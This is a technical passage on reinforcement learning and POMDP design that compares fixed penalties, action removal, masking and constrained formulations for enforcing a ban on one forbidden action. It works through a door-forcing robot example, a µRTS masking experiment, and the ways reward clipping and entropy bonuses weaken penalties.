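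Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, obtain an error that grows in this way. They study contextual bandits, in which a learner sees the current circumstances, picks one action and starts afresh in the next round. The learner must keep an expected cost within a budget and can weight that cost by at most Λ. They prove an inequality of the same form as the one above, in which the total violation multiplied by Λ − λ*, where λ* is the critical weight, is at most an error term. This term grows with Λ because a larger weight also magnifies mistakes in estimating the costs, so raising Λ indefinitely does not bring their limit on violations to zero.

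Both papers rely on Slater's condition, which requires some policy to keep the cost strictly below its limit. Pandit and colleagues use the margin between that policy's cost and the limit to show that λ* is finite. No policy can meet the condition for a complete ban, because the limit is N = 0 and no policy can take f fewer than zero times. For a single forbidden action, the range of the rewards gives a finite bound on ϱ* without requiring this margin.

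When γ is below 1, the limit on N restricts late uses of f less than early ones, because later uses are discounted more. With γ = 0.95, using f at step 50 adds only about 0.08 to N, so a policy with N = 0.01 could have a 13% chance of using f at that step.

### Theorems about penalised states

Most published results on sufficient penalties concern unsafe states, such as a robot falling over, rather than forbidden actions. Their formulas can give very different penalties.

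Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider an agent in a world without randomness. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C at every step, whatever it does. Some states are not unsafe themselves but make failure inevitable, as when a car is already too close to a pedestrian to stop. Thomas and colleagues assume that failure follows within H* steps of entering such a state. Their Lemma 3.1 guarantees that every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one if:

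C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards. The proof compares the best outcome of an unsafe action, which is r_max for H* steps and −C from then on, with the worst outcome of staying safe, which is r_min forever. The same type of comparison gives the general bound for f, except that here the agent cannot earn anything after it fails.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) also assume a deterministic world, but the agent receives the penalty only once, when it fails. They prove that a finite penalty can make every optimal policy avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable, provided that there is an upper limit on how long an agent can delay a failure that has become inevitable. Every larger penalty also works, and the resulting policies are the best of all the safe ones. Likewise, when a single action f is forbidden,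 every penalty value below ϱ* leads to the policies that are best without f.

The table gives the penalties that the formulas require when ordinary rewards range from 0 to 10. For the two results on unsafe states, failure can take up to ten steps to occur.

| Source of the bound | What happens after a violation | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues | The agent pays the penalty at every step and earns nothing else | 6.7 per step | 1.1 per step |
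| Massiani and colleagues | The agent pays the penalty once and earns nothing else | 162 | 127 |
| General bound for a forbidden action | The agent pays the penalty once per use and continues to earn rewards | 190 | 990 |

Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 makes the agent give more weight to later rewards. Smaller penalties are then enough for unsafe states, because a failure several steps ahead counts for more. The penalty for a forbidden action must be about five times larger, because it has to outweigh everything the agent might gain afterwards. A designer who used Thomas and colleagues' formula to penalize a forbidden action could set a reward of −1.1 when −990 is needed.

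Massiani and colleagues say that their theorem extends to an agent that can continue after a failure, as long as the penalty also covers the rewards the agent could collect afterwards. They leave the derivation to the reader. For an atomic action, the general bound above accounts for those rewards.

Their examples also show how much the required penalty depends on the ordinary rewards. In a simplified model of a satellite with γ = 0.6, the designer wants the satellite to settle at a certain distance. If it is rewarded only for being at rest at that distance, any penalty greater than zero is enough to prevent crashes and loss of contact. If it earns 1 whenever it is near that distance, however fast it is moving, the penalty has to be 111, because the satellite then earns reward for passing through on its way to failure. In the same way, a forbidden action needs a large penalty only if it helps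 the agent earn other rewards.

Larger penalties still work in theory, but Massiani and colleagues recommend the smallest sufficient one. A very large penalty can make the problem numerically ill-conditioned, so that small calculation errors have large effects, and can lead a learning agent to explore poorly.

### Why a single action is the easier case

An agent in a POMDP can always decline a forbidden action if it has at least one other action, so it can keep N at exactly zero from any belief, however noisy its observations are. An agent that must avoid a state may be unable to do so. For example, the driver of the car that is too close to the pedestrian can brake as hard as possible and still hit them.

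Unsafe states are even harder to handle when outcomes are random. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension of their lemma to this case, but its conditions conflict. Let p be the risk level at which they class an action as unsafe, and let q be the lowest probability that such an action leads to failure within H steps. Their formula for C works only if qγ^H is greater than p. They also note that q cannot exceed p, so no penalty satisfies the formula when γ is below 1.

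*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a bound for stochastic worlds, for undiscounted tasks that finish in either a safe or an unsafe end state. The reward for an unsafe end must be below both the lowest ordinary reward and (R_MIN − R_MAX)D/C. D is the agent's longest expected time to finish. C measures how much the choice of policy affects the probability of finishing safely. It is 1 in a deterministic world and close to 0 when outcomes are almost entirely random. The paper presents the bound as exact, but it is exact only in the worst case. A milder penalty is enough if the safe end is also the nearest one.

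The division by C reflects a real difficulty. Suppose one route earns 1 point more than another, but its chance of ending in an unsafe state is 0.1 percentage points higher. The agent collects the extra point in almost every run, but the added risk leads to the penalty in only about one run in 1,000, so the penalty must exceed 1,000 points to make the safer route better.

A forbidden action cannot produce this kind of trade-off. If a policy uses f in only 1 run in 1,000, we can change it to pick another action at the point where it would first have used f. The two policies behave identically in the other 999 runs, so any advantage of using f must come from the one run in which the agent also receives the full penalty. The general bound therefore contains no probabilities. It also contains no delay, because the agent receives the penalty at the moment it takes the action.

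Choosing the penalty is this simple only when the ban is complete. Suppose the robot may force the door in at most a quarter of its runs. The best policy within this limit is to push first and, if the door is jammed, toss a coin to decide between forcing it and taking the detour. No penalty makes that policy the only optimal one. With ϱ above −5, an optimal robot forces the door in at least half of its runs, and with ϱ below −5 it never does. At exactly −5, forcing a jammed door and taking the detour are equally good, so any mixture of the two is as good as any other. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that penalties alone are a poor way to enforce a nonzero limit on risk.

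## Choosing between a penalty and removing the action

Instead of penalising the forbidden action f, a designer can remove it, which means solving the same POMDP without f. The states, the observations and everything about the other actions stay the same. Only the set of actions changes, so the maximum in the value equation runs over the actions that remain:

V₀(b) = max over a ≠ f of [ r(b, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | b, a) V₀(τ(b, a, o)) ]

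The one-step test for the threshold uses the same function. To remove singing from *Crying Baby*, the designer deletes it from the model file's action list, along with every line that mentions it.

Removing the action also makes the model smaller. With two possible observations, a three-step plan specifies an action for 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 situations. The caregiver has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible plans with three actions, but only 2⁷ = 128 once singing is removed. Solvers discard most plans early, so solving time usually falls by a smaller factor than the number of plans.

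### Comparing the optimal values

Every policy that avoids f exists in both models and has the same expected return in both, because the agent never receives ϱ. The penalised model also contains the policies that use f. Extra policies cannot lower the maximum, so at every belief and for every penalty value:

V*(b) ≥ V₀(b)

The two values are equal when ϱ is at or below the threshold ϱ*. When ϱ is strictly below ϱ*, the two models also have the same optimal policies. In the door problem, a robot that cannot force the door has an expected return of 6.5. With a penalty value of −4, the optimum is 7, and with any value below −5, it is 6.5.

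With a penalty of −4, the robot gets the higher value by breaking the norm, so that value is no advantage to a designer who wants a strict ban.

With an approximate solver, even a nearly optimal policy may occasionally take a penalised action. Removing the action prevents this, however poor the policy is.

### When the rest of the model changes

Suppose the designer of the door problem chooses ϱ = −8, which is safely below the threshold of −5. Later the other entrance closes, and the detour no longer gets the robot inside. A robot that has pushed against a jammed door can now give up, which earns nothing, or force the door and deliver the parcel, which earns −8 + 10 = 2. The expected returns of the two plans, including the cost of the push, are:

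- Push, and force the door if it is jammed: −1 + ½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 5
- Push, and give up if it is jammed: −1 + ½ × 10 = 4

The robot therefore forces the door in half of its runs, although the penalty has not changed. The threshold has moved to −10 because complying used to mean taking a detour that lost 5 points, and now means missing a whole delivery.

The table shows what happens with ϱ = −8 when the reward for delivery changes as well.

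| Model | Return with force removed | Threshold | Best plan with ϱ = −8 | Its return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.5 | −5 | Detour if jammed | 6.5 |
| Detour closed | 4 | −10 | Force if jammed | 5 |
| Delivery worth 100 | 96.5 | −5 | Detour if jammed | 96.5 |
| Detour closed, delivery worth 100 | 49 | −100 | Force if jammed | 95 |

Raising the delivery reward to 100 doesn't change the threshold while the detour is open, because the robot delivers the parcel either way. Once the detour is closed, the same increase moves the threshold from −10 to −100. The chance of a jam doesn't affect the original threshold, which is −5 whether the door jams in 1% of runs or in 99%. A designer can't easily tell which changes are harmless without recalculating the threshold.

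A more cautious penalty still works after some changes to the problem, but not all. The bound based on the range of rewards was −35 for the original problem. A penalty below that would still have prevented the action after the detour closed, but not after the delivery reward also increased, which lowers the bound to −215.

Removing the action requires no such recalculation. A robot that cannot force the door will deliver fewer parcels when the detour closes, but it will not start breaking doors. This guarantee depends only on the list of actions. If someone later adds an action for ramming the door with a trolley, neither removing f nor penalizing f will apply to that action.

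### Why an action cannot lead to an impossible state

A designer cannot get the same guarantee by giving the action no successor state, because every POMDP action must have one. Nickles and Rettinger remark that the designer also cannot make the action always lead to an "impossible" state. A rule they give elsewhere in their paper for correcting an agent's beliefs with logical knowledge shows why. If the logic guarantees that some statement holds after an action, the agent sets the probability of every state that contradicts the statement to zero and rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1.

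Suppose a faulty model of the baby leaves a 5% chance of hunger after feeding, but the logic guarantees that a fed baby is sated. The agent sets the probability of hunger to zero and rescales the probability of being sated from 0.95 to 1.

If the designer declares singing impossible, the rule sets the probabilities of both states to zero, because in PDeL every statement holds after an impossible action, including contradictory ones. These probabilities can't be rescaled to add up to 1. The designer could add another state for the agent to end up in, but it would have its own reward like any other state, so the agent would again be weighing a penalty.

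The difficulty concerns where an action leads, and a designer can avoid it by changing which actions are available. The definition in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) makes this easy for agents that see the full state. It lets an action's transition probabilities in a state sum to either 1 or 0, and a sum of 0 can mark the action as unavailable there. Under Nickles and Rettinger's definition, the designer has to shorten the list of actions instead.

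### A penalty of minus infinity

An infinite penalty seems to forbid the action as strictly as removal does, while leaving it in the model. Nickles and Rettinger define rewards as real numbers, which exclude minus infinity, so the designer first has to extend the definition. The return G + ϱN is then minus infinity for any policy with a positive chance of using f, and G for every other policy. The optimal policy is therefore the best one that never uses f, no matter how the other rewards and probabilities change.

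Giving an action a reward of negative infinity is the same as removing it, in different notation. Optimisation researchers similarly write a restriction as a function that is zero inside the permitted set and infinite outside it. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue et al., 2023), for example, uses such a function to keep a learning algorithm's variables within their permitted ranges.

A reward of minus infinity causes numerical problems in a solver. If a plan starts with the forbidden action f, every entry in its value vector is minus infinity. The solver multiplies each entry by the probability of the corresponding state, which is zero if the agent has ruled that state out. Zero times infinity is undefined, so standard floating-point arithmetic returns NaN ("not a number"), which can spread through the rest of the calculation.

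A huge finite penalty avoids this error but can lose smaller rewards to rounding. Near 10¹⁸, double-precision numbers are 128 apart, so adding a delivery reward of 10 to −10¹⁸ leaves it unchanged. Plans that never use f keep their correct values, but a plan that uses f gets the same value whether or not it also delivers the parcel.

With an infinite penalty, a policy that uses the forbidden action f once in a million runs has the same expected return, minus infinity, as one that uses it at every step. This does no harm if some policy avoids f entirely, which is always possible when the ban covers only one of several actions. Giving a state a reward of minus infinity is riskier, because every policy may have some small chance of reaching that state, in which case all policies have the same expected return.

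### Capping the expected number of violations

Constrained decision processes offer a more general way to express a ban. They keep the norm out of the reward function and give it a function of its own. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, define a constrained POMDP as a POMDP with a cost for each state and action, which is never negative, and a cap ĉ on the expected discounted sum of those costs. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those that respect the cap from the starting belief b₀:

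maximise V_R(b₀) subject to V_C(b₀) ≤ ĉ

Here V_R is the expected discounted sum of rewards, and V_C is the expected discounted sum of costs. If each use of f has a cost of 1 and other actions have none, V_C is the violation count N. Capping N at zero is the same as removing f, because N is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it can be zero only if the probability of using f is zero at every step.

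Caps above zero behave differently, as Ho and colleagues show with the example of a rover in a cave. The rover can drive through tunnel A, which has the higher reward, or tunnel B. Tunnel A has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would cause 10 units of wheel damage, while tunnel B is certain to be clear. The cap on damage is 5, and the rover's sensor is right 80% of the time.

If the sensor reports rocks, the expected cost of tunnel A rises to 8, which is above the cap, but the optimal policy still sends the rover through A. The expected cost after a clear reading is only 2, so the average over both readings is 5, which satisfies the cap as measured from the start. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" because in half of all runs the rover takes A when its expected cost is already known to exceed the cap, although a lower-cost route is open.

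The door problem with a cap of ½ on N has the same flaw. Pushing first and forcing the door whenever it is jammed respects the cap, but a robot that finds the door jammed is then certain to use force. Ho and colleagues fix this by applying the cap again at every later belief, taking into account the costs so far. A complete ban doesn't need this fix, because if N is zero from the start, it is also zero from every belief the agent can reach.

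Caps in general have other complications that a complete ban avoids:

- There may be no policy that respects the cap, as both *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) and *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) point out. An agent with at least one other action can always respect a cap of zero on f.
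- The optimal policy may have to choose at random. For an agent that sees the state and has one cap, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* reports that randomising in a single state is enough. Under a complete ban, a policy without any randomness can be optimal.
- The usual recursive equation may fail, so a solver cannot simply work backwards from the last step. According to *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023), a linear program can find the optimal policy when the agent sees the state. In such a program, the variables describe how often the agent takes each action in each state. A cap of zero sets all the variables for f to zero, so the designer can delete them, and what is left is an ordinary model without f that the usual methods can solve.

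### Three objections to fixed penalties

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that developers of deep learning systems should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. A fixed penalty may not lead to the solution of the constrained problem, it takes a lot of work to tune, and it lets the system trade the requirement away, according to the paper. The requirements it discusses include fairness limits, memory budgets and safety levels, most of which allow some intermediate amount of what they restrict. A complete ban on one action is a special case, and the objections do not all apply to it equally.

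A fixed penalty can miss the constrained solution. Ramirez and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε that lies strictly between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. With a fixed penalty c, the problem becomes to minimise cos x + c sin x. This function is concave on the interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint and no value of c gives the right answer. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x larger than necessary.

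If the limit is lowered to zero, however, the right answer is x = 0, and any c above 1 gives that answer. Penalties therefore fail in this example only when the limit is between the extremes.

Research on constrained agents shows the same pattern. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in another place. One optimal policy chooses at random between the two available moves at each step, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns a policy that meets the requirements. Moskovitz and colleagues call the belief that one fixed weight can replace a constraint "the scalarization fallacy", but they say a model without constraints can give nearly the same policy when the limit is close to the lowest or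 highest possible value.

For a single forbidden action f in a finite model, a large enough finite penalty always enforces the ban exactly. At each step the agent either takes f or doesn't, and lowering the probability of taking f lowers the expected gain from it in proportion.

If an agent can violate a limit of zero by arbitrarily small amounts, there may be no finite penalty large enough to enforce the limit. Suppose an agent gains a reward of √x by exceeding a speed limit by x and receives a penalty of cx. Its best choice is x = 1/(4c²), which shrinks as c grows but never reaches zero, because a small enough excess always adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

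Neural networks can bring this problem back even for a single action. The argument for a finite threshold assumes that the agent can stop using f at one belief without changing its behaviour elsewhere. A network uses the same parameters for many beliefs, so this may be impossible.

Finding a suitable penalty can take several training runs. In one of Ramirez and colleagues' examples, a developer wants a neural network in which at least half of the parameters are zero. Finding a penalty that worked took seven training runs, even when the search range was halved each time. In another example, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within one percentage point of that target. The 14 smallest fell short, and the six largest gave 75% or more. The coefficient that came closest produced a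 classifier with 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for a method that adjusts the penalty during training. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well have found a coefficient that worked.

These results overstate the difficulty for a complete ban. The six largest coefficients all met the requirement but exceeded it at the expense of accuracy. Under a complete ban, the violation count of f cannot go below zero, so a penalty value below the threshold cannot exceed the requirement. With an exact solver, a larger penalty does not make the agent do worse.

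Choosing a large enough penalty still takes some work. A designer who has computed V₀ to find the exact threshold already has the optimal policy with the action removed, so the penalty adds nothing. The cruder bound doesn't require computing V₀, but it too may need recalculating when the model changes.

Ramirez and colleagues give automatic adjustment of the penalty as their example of an alternative. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the common form of this method. The agent trains on the reward minus λ times the cost, while a second process raises λ if the agent exceeds the cap and lowers it if the agent is below the cap. With a cap of zero, λ can never fall, because N is never negative.

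In the door problem, suppose that λ starts at 0 and rises by 1.5 times the violation count after each round of planning. It rises to 1.5, 3, 3.75, 4.5 and then 5.25, where the robot stops forcing the door and λ stops rising. If the detour then closes, the robot starts forcing jammed doors again, and λ takes seven more rounds to pass the new threshold of 10. The method corrects a penalty that has become too small, but only after violations occur. Those violations are harmless if they occur in a simulation rather than in the building.

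*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* states that the method converges to the optimal policy given unlimited data. This is too strong for caps in general because, as Moskovitz and colleagues point out, the guarantee covers only the average of the agent's behaviour during training. When they trained a simulated walker to keep its height below a limit, it alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground. They argue informally that a cap of zero does not cause such swings, because λ never falls and so the agent has no reason to return to its old behaviour.

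The objection that a penalty turns a requirement into a trade-off applies fully to a ban. Ramirez and colleagues observe that a constraint specifies a level that others can check and contest, and that relaxing it visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning.

In the original door problem, changing ϱ from −8 to −4 takes the robot from never forcing the door to forcing it in half of its runs, even though the change looks like a minor adjustment. The norm can also weaken without any change to ϱ, for example if the detour closes or a colleague unaware of the norm raises the reward for delivery. If the action is removed instead, lifting the ban means putting f back on the list of actions, which people are unlikely to mistake for tuning.

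A designer can reduce the problem by recording the threshold, and the model used to calculate it, next to the penalty. Others can then check the threshold, but someone has to keep the record up to date.

Ramirez and colleagues advise developers not to rely on automatic adjustment when the set of permitted solutions has a simple structure, but to enforce the requirement directly so that it holds throughout training. The set of policies that never use f is very simple, so this advice favors removing f. They also warn that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it on new data. Removing f from the action set prevents this, because the agent then cannot use f even in unfamiliar situations.

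### When a penalty is the better choice

Removing forbidden actions can leave an agent with no actions to choose from. Suppose the corridor outside the jammed door is an escape route where the robot must not stand, and the robot can only force the door or wait. Each action breaks a norm. Removing both leaves the value equation with nothing to maximise over, and giving both an infinite penalty makes them tie. With finite penalties of −20 for forcing the door and −50 for blocking the route, the robot forces the door.

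When the two norms conflict, the relative sizes of their penalties determine which one the robot violates, so the designer has to judge how serious each violation is and set the penalties accordingly. If both norms receive the same very large penalty, the robot will mainly try to keep the discounted number of violations low. That suits the equally important norms that Nickles and Rettinger assume, but it would be wrong for an agent whose norms differ greatly in importance.

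A penalty also lets the agent break the norm in an emergency. Suppose the detour is closed, delivery is worth 100, and someone may be trapped behind the jammed door. If rescuing them is worth 1,000 and ϱ is −500, forcing the door when the chance of a trapped person is p has an expected return of:

100 + 1,000p − 500

This is positive when p is above 0.4. The robot doesn't force the door just for a parcel, but does if it thinks someone probably needs help. If the force action were removed, the robot would do nothing even if it were certain that someone needed help.

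A penalty allows violations in an emergency through the same mechanism that causes the accidental violations in the changed door problem. The robot would also break the door for a parcel worth 600, since it compares only numbers. A penalty therefore handles emergencies well only if their rewards are set properly and nothing less important has a comparable reward. A designer who knows in advance which emergencies should count can write them into the norm as exceptions, although the norm then depends on the state.

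The last advantage of a penalty is that it requires no change to the solver, whereas a cap above zero may need a linear program or an algorithm that adjusts λ. Ramirez and colleagues accept that this convenience is valuable, and they recommend penalties or similar methods for soft preferences. Convenience is a weaker argument against removal than against a cap, because an ordinary solver can handle a model with one fewer action. It matters mostly when the designer cannot edit the list of actions, for instance because other programs depend on it. Even then, a learning agent can often get the same effect as removal by masking f, which means setting its probability to zero before drawing an action.

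### Mixing moral penalties with task rewards

In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) object to putting moral penalties into the same function as task rewards. They draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral, legal and other norms have in common. It treats morality and self-interest as separate domains, each with its own standard. They argue that we need a reward function that represents morality alone to call an agent's behaviour right or wrong.

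One of Knoks and Slavkovik's examples is a 2019 system by Noothigattu and colleagues that learns to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The ordinary game gives 200 points for eating a frightened ghost. The system derives a second set of rewards from demonstrations of the desired behaviour. This set gives eating ghosts a weight of about −0.97, but it also gives positive weights to eating dots, which is just a way to score points. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that these rewards blend the two domains and leave "no principled basis" for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

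Nickles and Rettinger's rule mixes rewards in the same way. The rewards in the door problem include −8, which represents a prohibition, as well as −1 for pushing and −5 for the detour, which represent only time and effort.

If a designer has written a norm down, observers can judge behaviour by the norm itself, which Nickles and Rettinger keep in a knowledge base outside the reward function. An observer who knows that forcing the door is forbidden can identify every violation without looking at the rewards. Knoks and Slavkovik accept this for research on normative multi-agent systems, the field for which Nickles and Rettinger wrote. They say that when researchers begin with a stipulated set of moral norms, it is natural to call behaviour moral to the extent that it complies with them. A designer can also store the norm as a separate cost function and add it to the task rewards only when running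 the solver.

The reply leaves a deeper mismatch between prohibitions and penalties. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish verdicts on an action as a whole, such as "forbidden", from considerations for or against it, which vary in strength. They hold that a reward cannot express a verdict like "forbidden", because rewards come in degrees and an action is either forbidden or not. On their analysis, a reward of −8 gives the robot at most a reason not to force the door, and stronger reasons can outweigh it.

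A designer sometimes wants the agent to be able to break a norm when that is the best choice. In an example that Knoks and Slavkovik take from the philosopher Peter Singer, a person can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise still matters, which is why the person may feel the need to apologise. A finite penalty works similarly, because the agent incurs it even when breaking the norm is the best choice. Removing the action suits norms that nothing should outweigh.

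Makarova and Abbas also keep the norm and the task apart during planning. They look for the policy with the highest task reward among those that satisfy the norm. Their example is a home care robot that could finish its tasks sooner by serving breakfast before the shower, although the person it looks after expects the shower first. Their algorithm handles complicated norms like this one, but it guarantees only a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes cannot improve. Forbidding a single action f does not require such an algorithm, because the policies that satisfy the norm are those that never use f. An exact solver can find the best of them once f is removed.

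In more recent work that Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rank several reward functions by importance. The agent maximises the most important one first and uses the others only to choose among the policies that remain. If avoiding violations comes first and the task second, the agent never uses f when it has an alternative, however large the task rewards are. When every action breaks a norm, it can still choose the policy with the fewest violations.

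Knoks and Slavkovik prefer this to a single mixed reward, but they object that the order is the same in every situation, whereas most philosophers think the relative importance of moral considerations can vary. A robot that always ranked the ban on forcing doors first would leave the door shut even if someone were trapped behind it.

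## Training an agent on the penalised reward

A solver reads the penalty ϱ from the model before planning. A learning agent usually has no model, so it acts, receives rewards, and gradually shifts towards the actions that have earned high rewards. The penalty still has to be below the threshold ϱ*, because otherwise an agent that learns well will learn to use the forbidden action f. But the agent may also fail to learn the behaviour that the reward function implies, and a very large penalty makes this more likely.

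### Taking the forbidden action to learn its cost

The agent normally has to take f to discover that its reward is ϱ. Many learning agents choose the action they estimate to be best, but with a small probability ε they explore by picking an action at random. Suppose the robot at the jammed door learns this way with ε = 0.1. It has four actions, so it forces the door by chance on 2.5% of steps, even after it has learned that this is a bad choice. Over 10,000 runs of three steps each, it forces the door about 750 times. The designer can reduce ε as training goes on, or train the robot in a simulation.

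The penalty takes few trials to learn because it is the same in every state. The later benefits of f can take much longer to learn, so a penalty that is too weak may appear to work. One example is the robot that earns 10 per step inside a building and nothing outside, with γ = 0.95 and ϱ = −180. Forcing the door gains it 10 points in the long run, but it needs 58 steps inside to make up for the penalty. If every training run ends sooner than that, forcing the door always looks like a loss, and the robot learns not to do it. If someone later trains the robot on longer runs with the same penalty, it may start breaking in.

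*Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem for agents that have to learn which situations are unsafe. As an agent becomes safer, it experiences fewer violations, so it has less data for estimating where they occur, and its behaviour eventually becomes less safe. A ban on one action avoids most of this problem, because the designer already knows which action is forbidden and the ban applies everywhere. The agent's estimate of what f leads to can still become outdated.

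### Why the probability of f never reaches zero

Policy gradient algorithms train a neural network that gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the agent draws its action at random from these:

π(a) = exp(l_a) / Σ exp(l_j)

Here l_a is the score of action a, and the sum runs over all actions. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so f has a positive probability however low its score. For example, an agent that takes f with probability 0.001 at each step has a 63% chance of taking it at least once in 1,000 steps.

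Training also lowers this probability more and more slowly. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) show in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the average change in an action's score from one update is proportional to π(a) multiplied by the action's advantage, which is its expected return minus the average return of the current policy. As f becomes rarer, the agent receives the penalty less often and the average correction shrinks. Suppose there are only two actions, f has an expected return lower by Δ, and the learning rate is η. After t updates, the probability of f is roughly 1/(2ηΔt), so reaching 0.1% takes about ten times as many updates as reaching 1%.

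Many algorithms also reward the agent for varying its choices, through an entropy bonus with weight β. An agent that is optimal under the combined reward takes the forbidden action f exp(−Δ/β) times as often as the best action, where Δ is the difference in value between the two. When the negative reward ϱ is −6, a robot that has found the door jammed does 1 point better by taking the detour than by forcing the door. Counting only these two actions, it forces the door about once in 22,000 cases if β is 0.1, but in 27% of cases if β is 1. Each further reduction of ϱ by 2.3β makes forcing the door about ten times rarer. A designer who uses an entropy bonus therefore needs to set ϱ below the threshold by several times β.

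The remaining probability can also distort the rest of the agent's behaviour. If the agent takes f on 1% of steps and ϱ is −100, it loses 1 point per step on average, so it may learn to finish early even when it has useful work left. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warn that penalties in general can lead an agent to end its task as soon as possible.

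After training, the designer can have the agent take its most probable action instead of drawing one at random. The agent then won't use f by chance, but it will still use f when the network gives f the highest probability.

### When training software weakens the penalty

Training software often changes the rewards before the agent learns from them. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, list the changes made by the software they used to run Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common policy gradient algorithm. The software divides each reward by a running measure of how much returns vary, then clips the result to a fixed range, usually −10 to 10.

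Clipping can remove most of a large penalty. In the earlier example with rewards from 0 to 10 and γ = 0.99, the general bound requires ϱ to be below −990. If the designer chooses −1,000 and the software divides rewards by 10, the penalty becomes −100, and clipping then raises it to −10. This is equivalent to −100 on the original scale, only about a tenth of what the bound requires. The largest penalty that the software passes on in full is the lower clipping limit multiplied by the number the software divides by. That number changes during training, so the designer should check it more than once.

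A penalty that isn't clipped can cause a different problem. The same software rescales the advantages in each batch of experience by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If one sample in a batch of 100 has an advantage of −1,000 and the others are close to zero, the standard deviation is about 100. A 1-point difference in advantage between two permitted actions then shrinks to about 0.01, so the agent learns very little about its task from that batch.

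Some reward functions have a lower limit of zero, which can cancel a penalty completely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for a maths problem that gives partial credit for correct steps. It subtracts 0.3 if the model reasons in circles without reaching the correct answer and 0.5 if the model omits the required answer format, then raises any negative total to zero. A circular answer with a partial credit of 0.2 therefore loses only 0.2, and one with no credit loses nothing. With the same limit, a penalty for f would also have the least effect when the agent is doing badly at its task, which may be when it has the strongest incentive to take f.

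### Penalties and masks in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón also compared penalties with masking. Their agents played µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, and earned 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base. Each game lasted up to 200 steps.

For every action, the agent has to choose a unit to command by selecting a square on the map. It can select any square but usually has only two units, so most choices are invalid. A random choice is valid with probability 0.125 on a 4×4 map and 0.0034 on a 24×24 map.

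The researchers either masked the invalid units or gave every invalid action a reward of 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1. They trained each agent with PPO for 500,000 steps and ran each setting with four random seeds. The table shows the average return over the last ten games.

| Treatment of invalid actions | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 30.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Penalty of −0.01 | 40.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
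| Penalty of −0.1 | 30.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Penalty of −1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Mask | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| Mask in training, removed for testing | 33.53 | 25.93 | 17.32 | 17.37 |

With only four seeds, small differences in the table mean little. For instance, three successful runs and one complete failure would average exactly 30. But the gap between masking and penalties on the three larger maps is far too wide to be due to chance.

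The penalties stopped most invalid actions, but the agents did not learn to harvest. Agents with a negative penalty almost never chose an invalid unit, except on the largest map with a penalty of −1, where they did so about 50 times per game. An agent penalised for nearly everything it tries can learn to avoid penalties long before it learns to earn points. On the 4×4 map, agents with a penalty of −1 chose no invalid units and earned nothing. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the large penalty discouraged exploration.

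Masking an action means replacing its score with a very large negative number, such as −10⁸, before applying the softmax. This is much more effective than putting a large negative number in the reward function, because the exponential of −10⁸ is so small that a computer stores it as zero. The agent therefore cannot select the action, even at the start of training.

The calculation that updates the network must also use the mask. Huang and Ontañón tested agents that used the mask when sampling actions but not in the updates. On the 24×24 map, these agents needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents that used the mask in both steps, and had policies that changed much more abruptly between updates.

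When the researchers removed the mask after training, the agents made about 81 invalid choices per game on the 4×4 map and about 166 on the 16×16 map. Training does not correct a masked action's score, so the agents had never learned to avoid these actions. On the three larger maps, they still did much better than agents trained with penalties, as Huang and Ontañón point out, but on the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of −0.01 did better.

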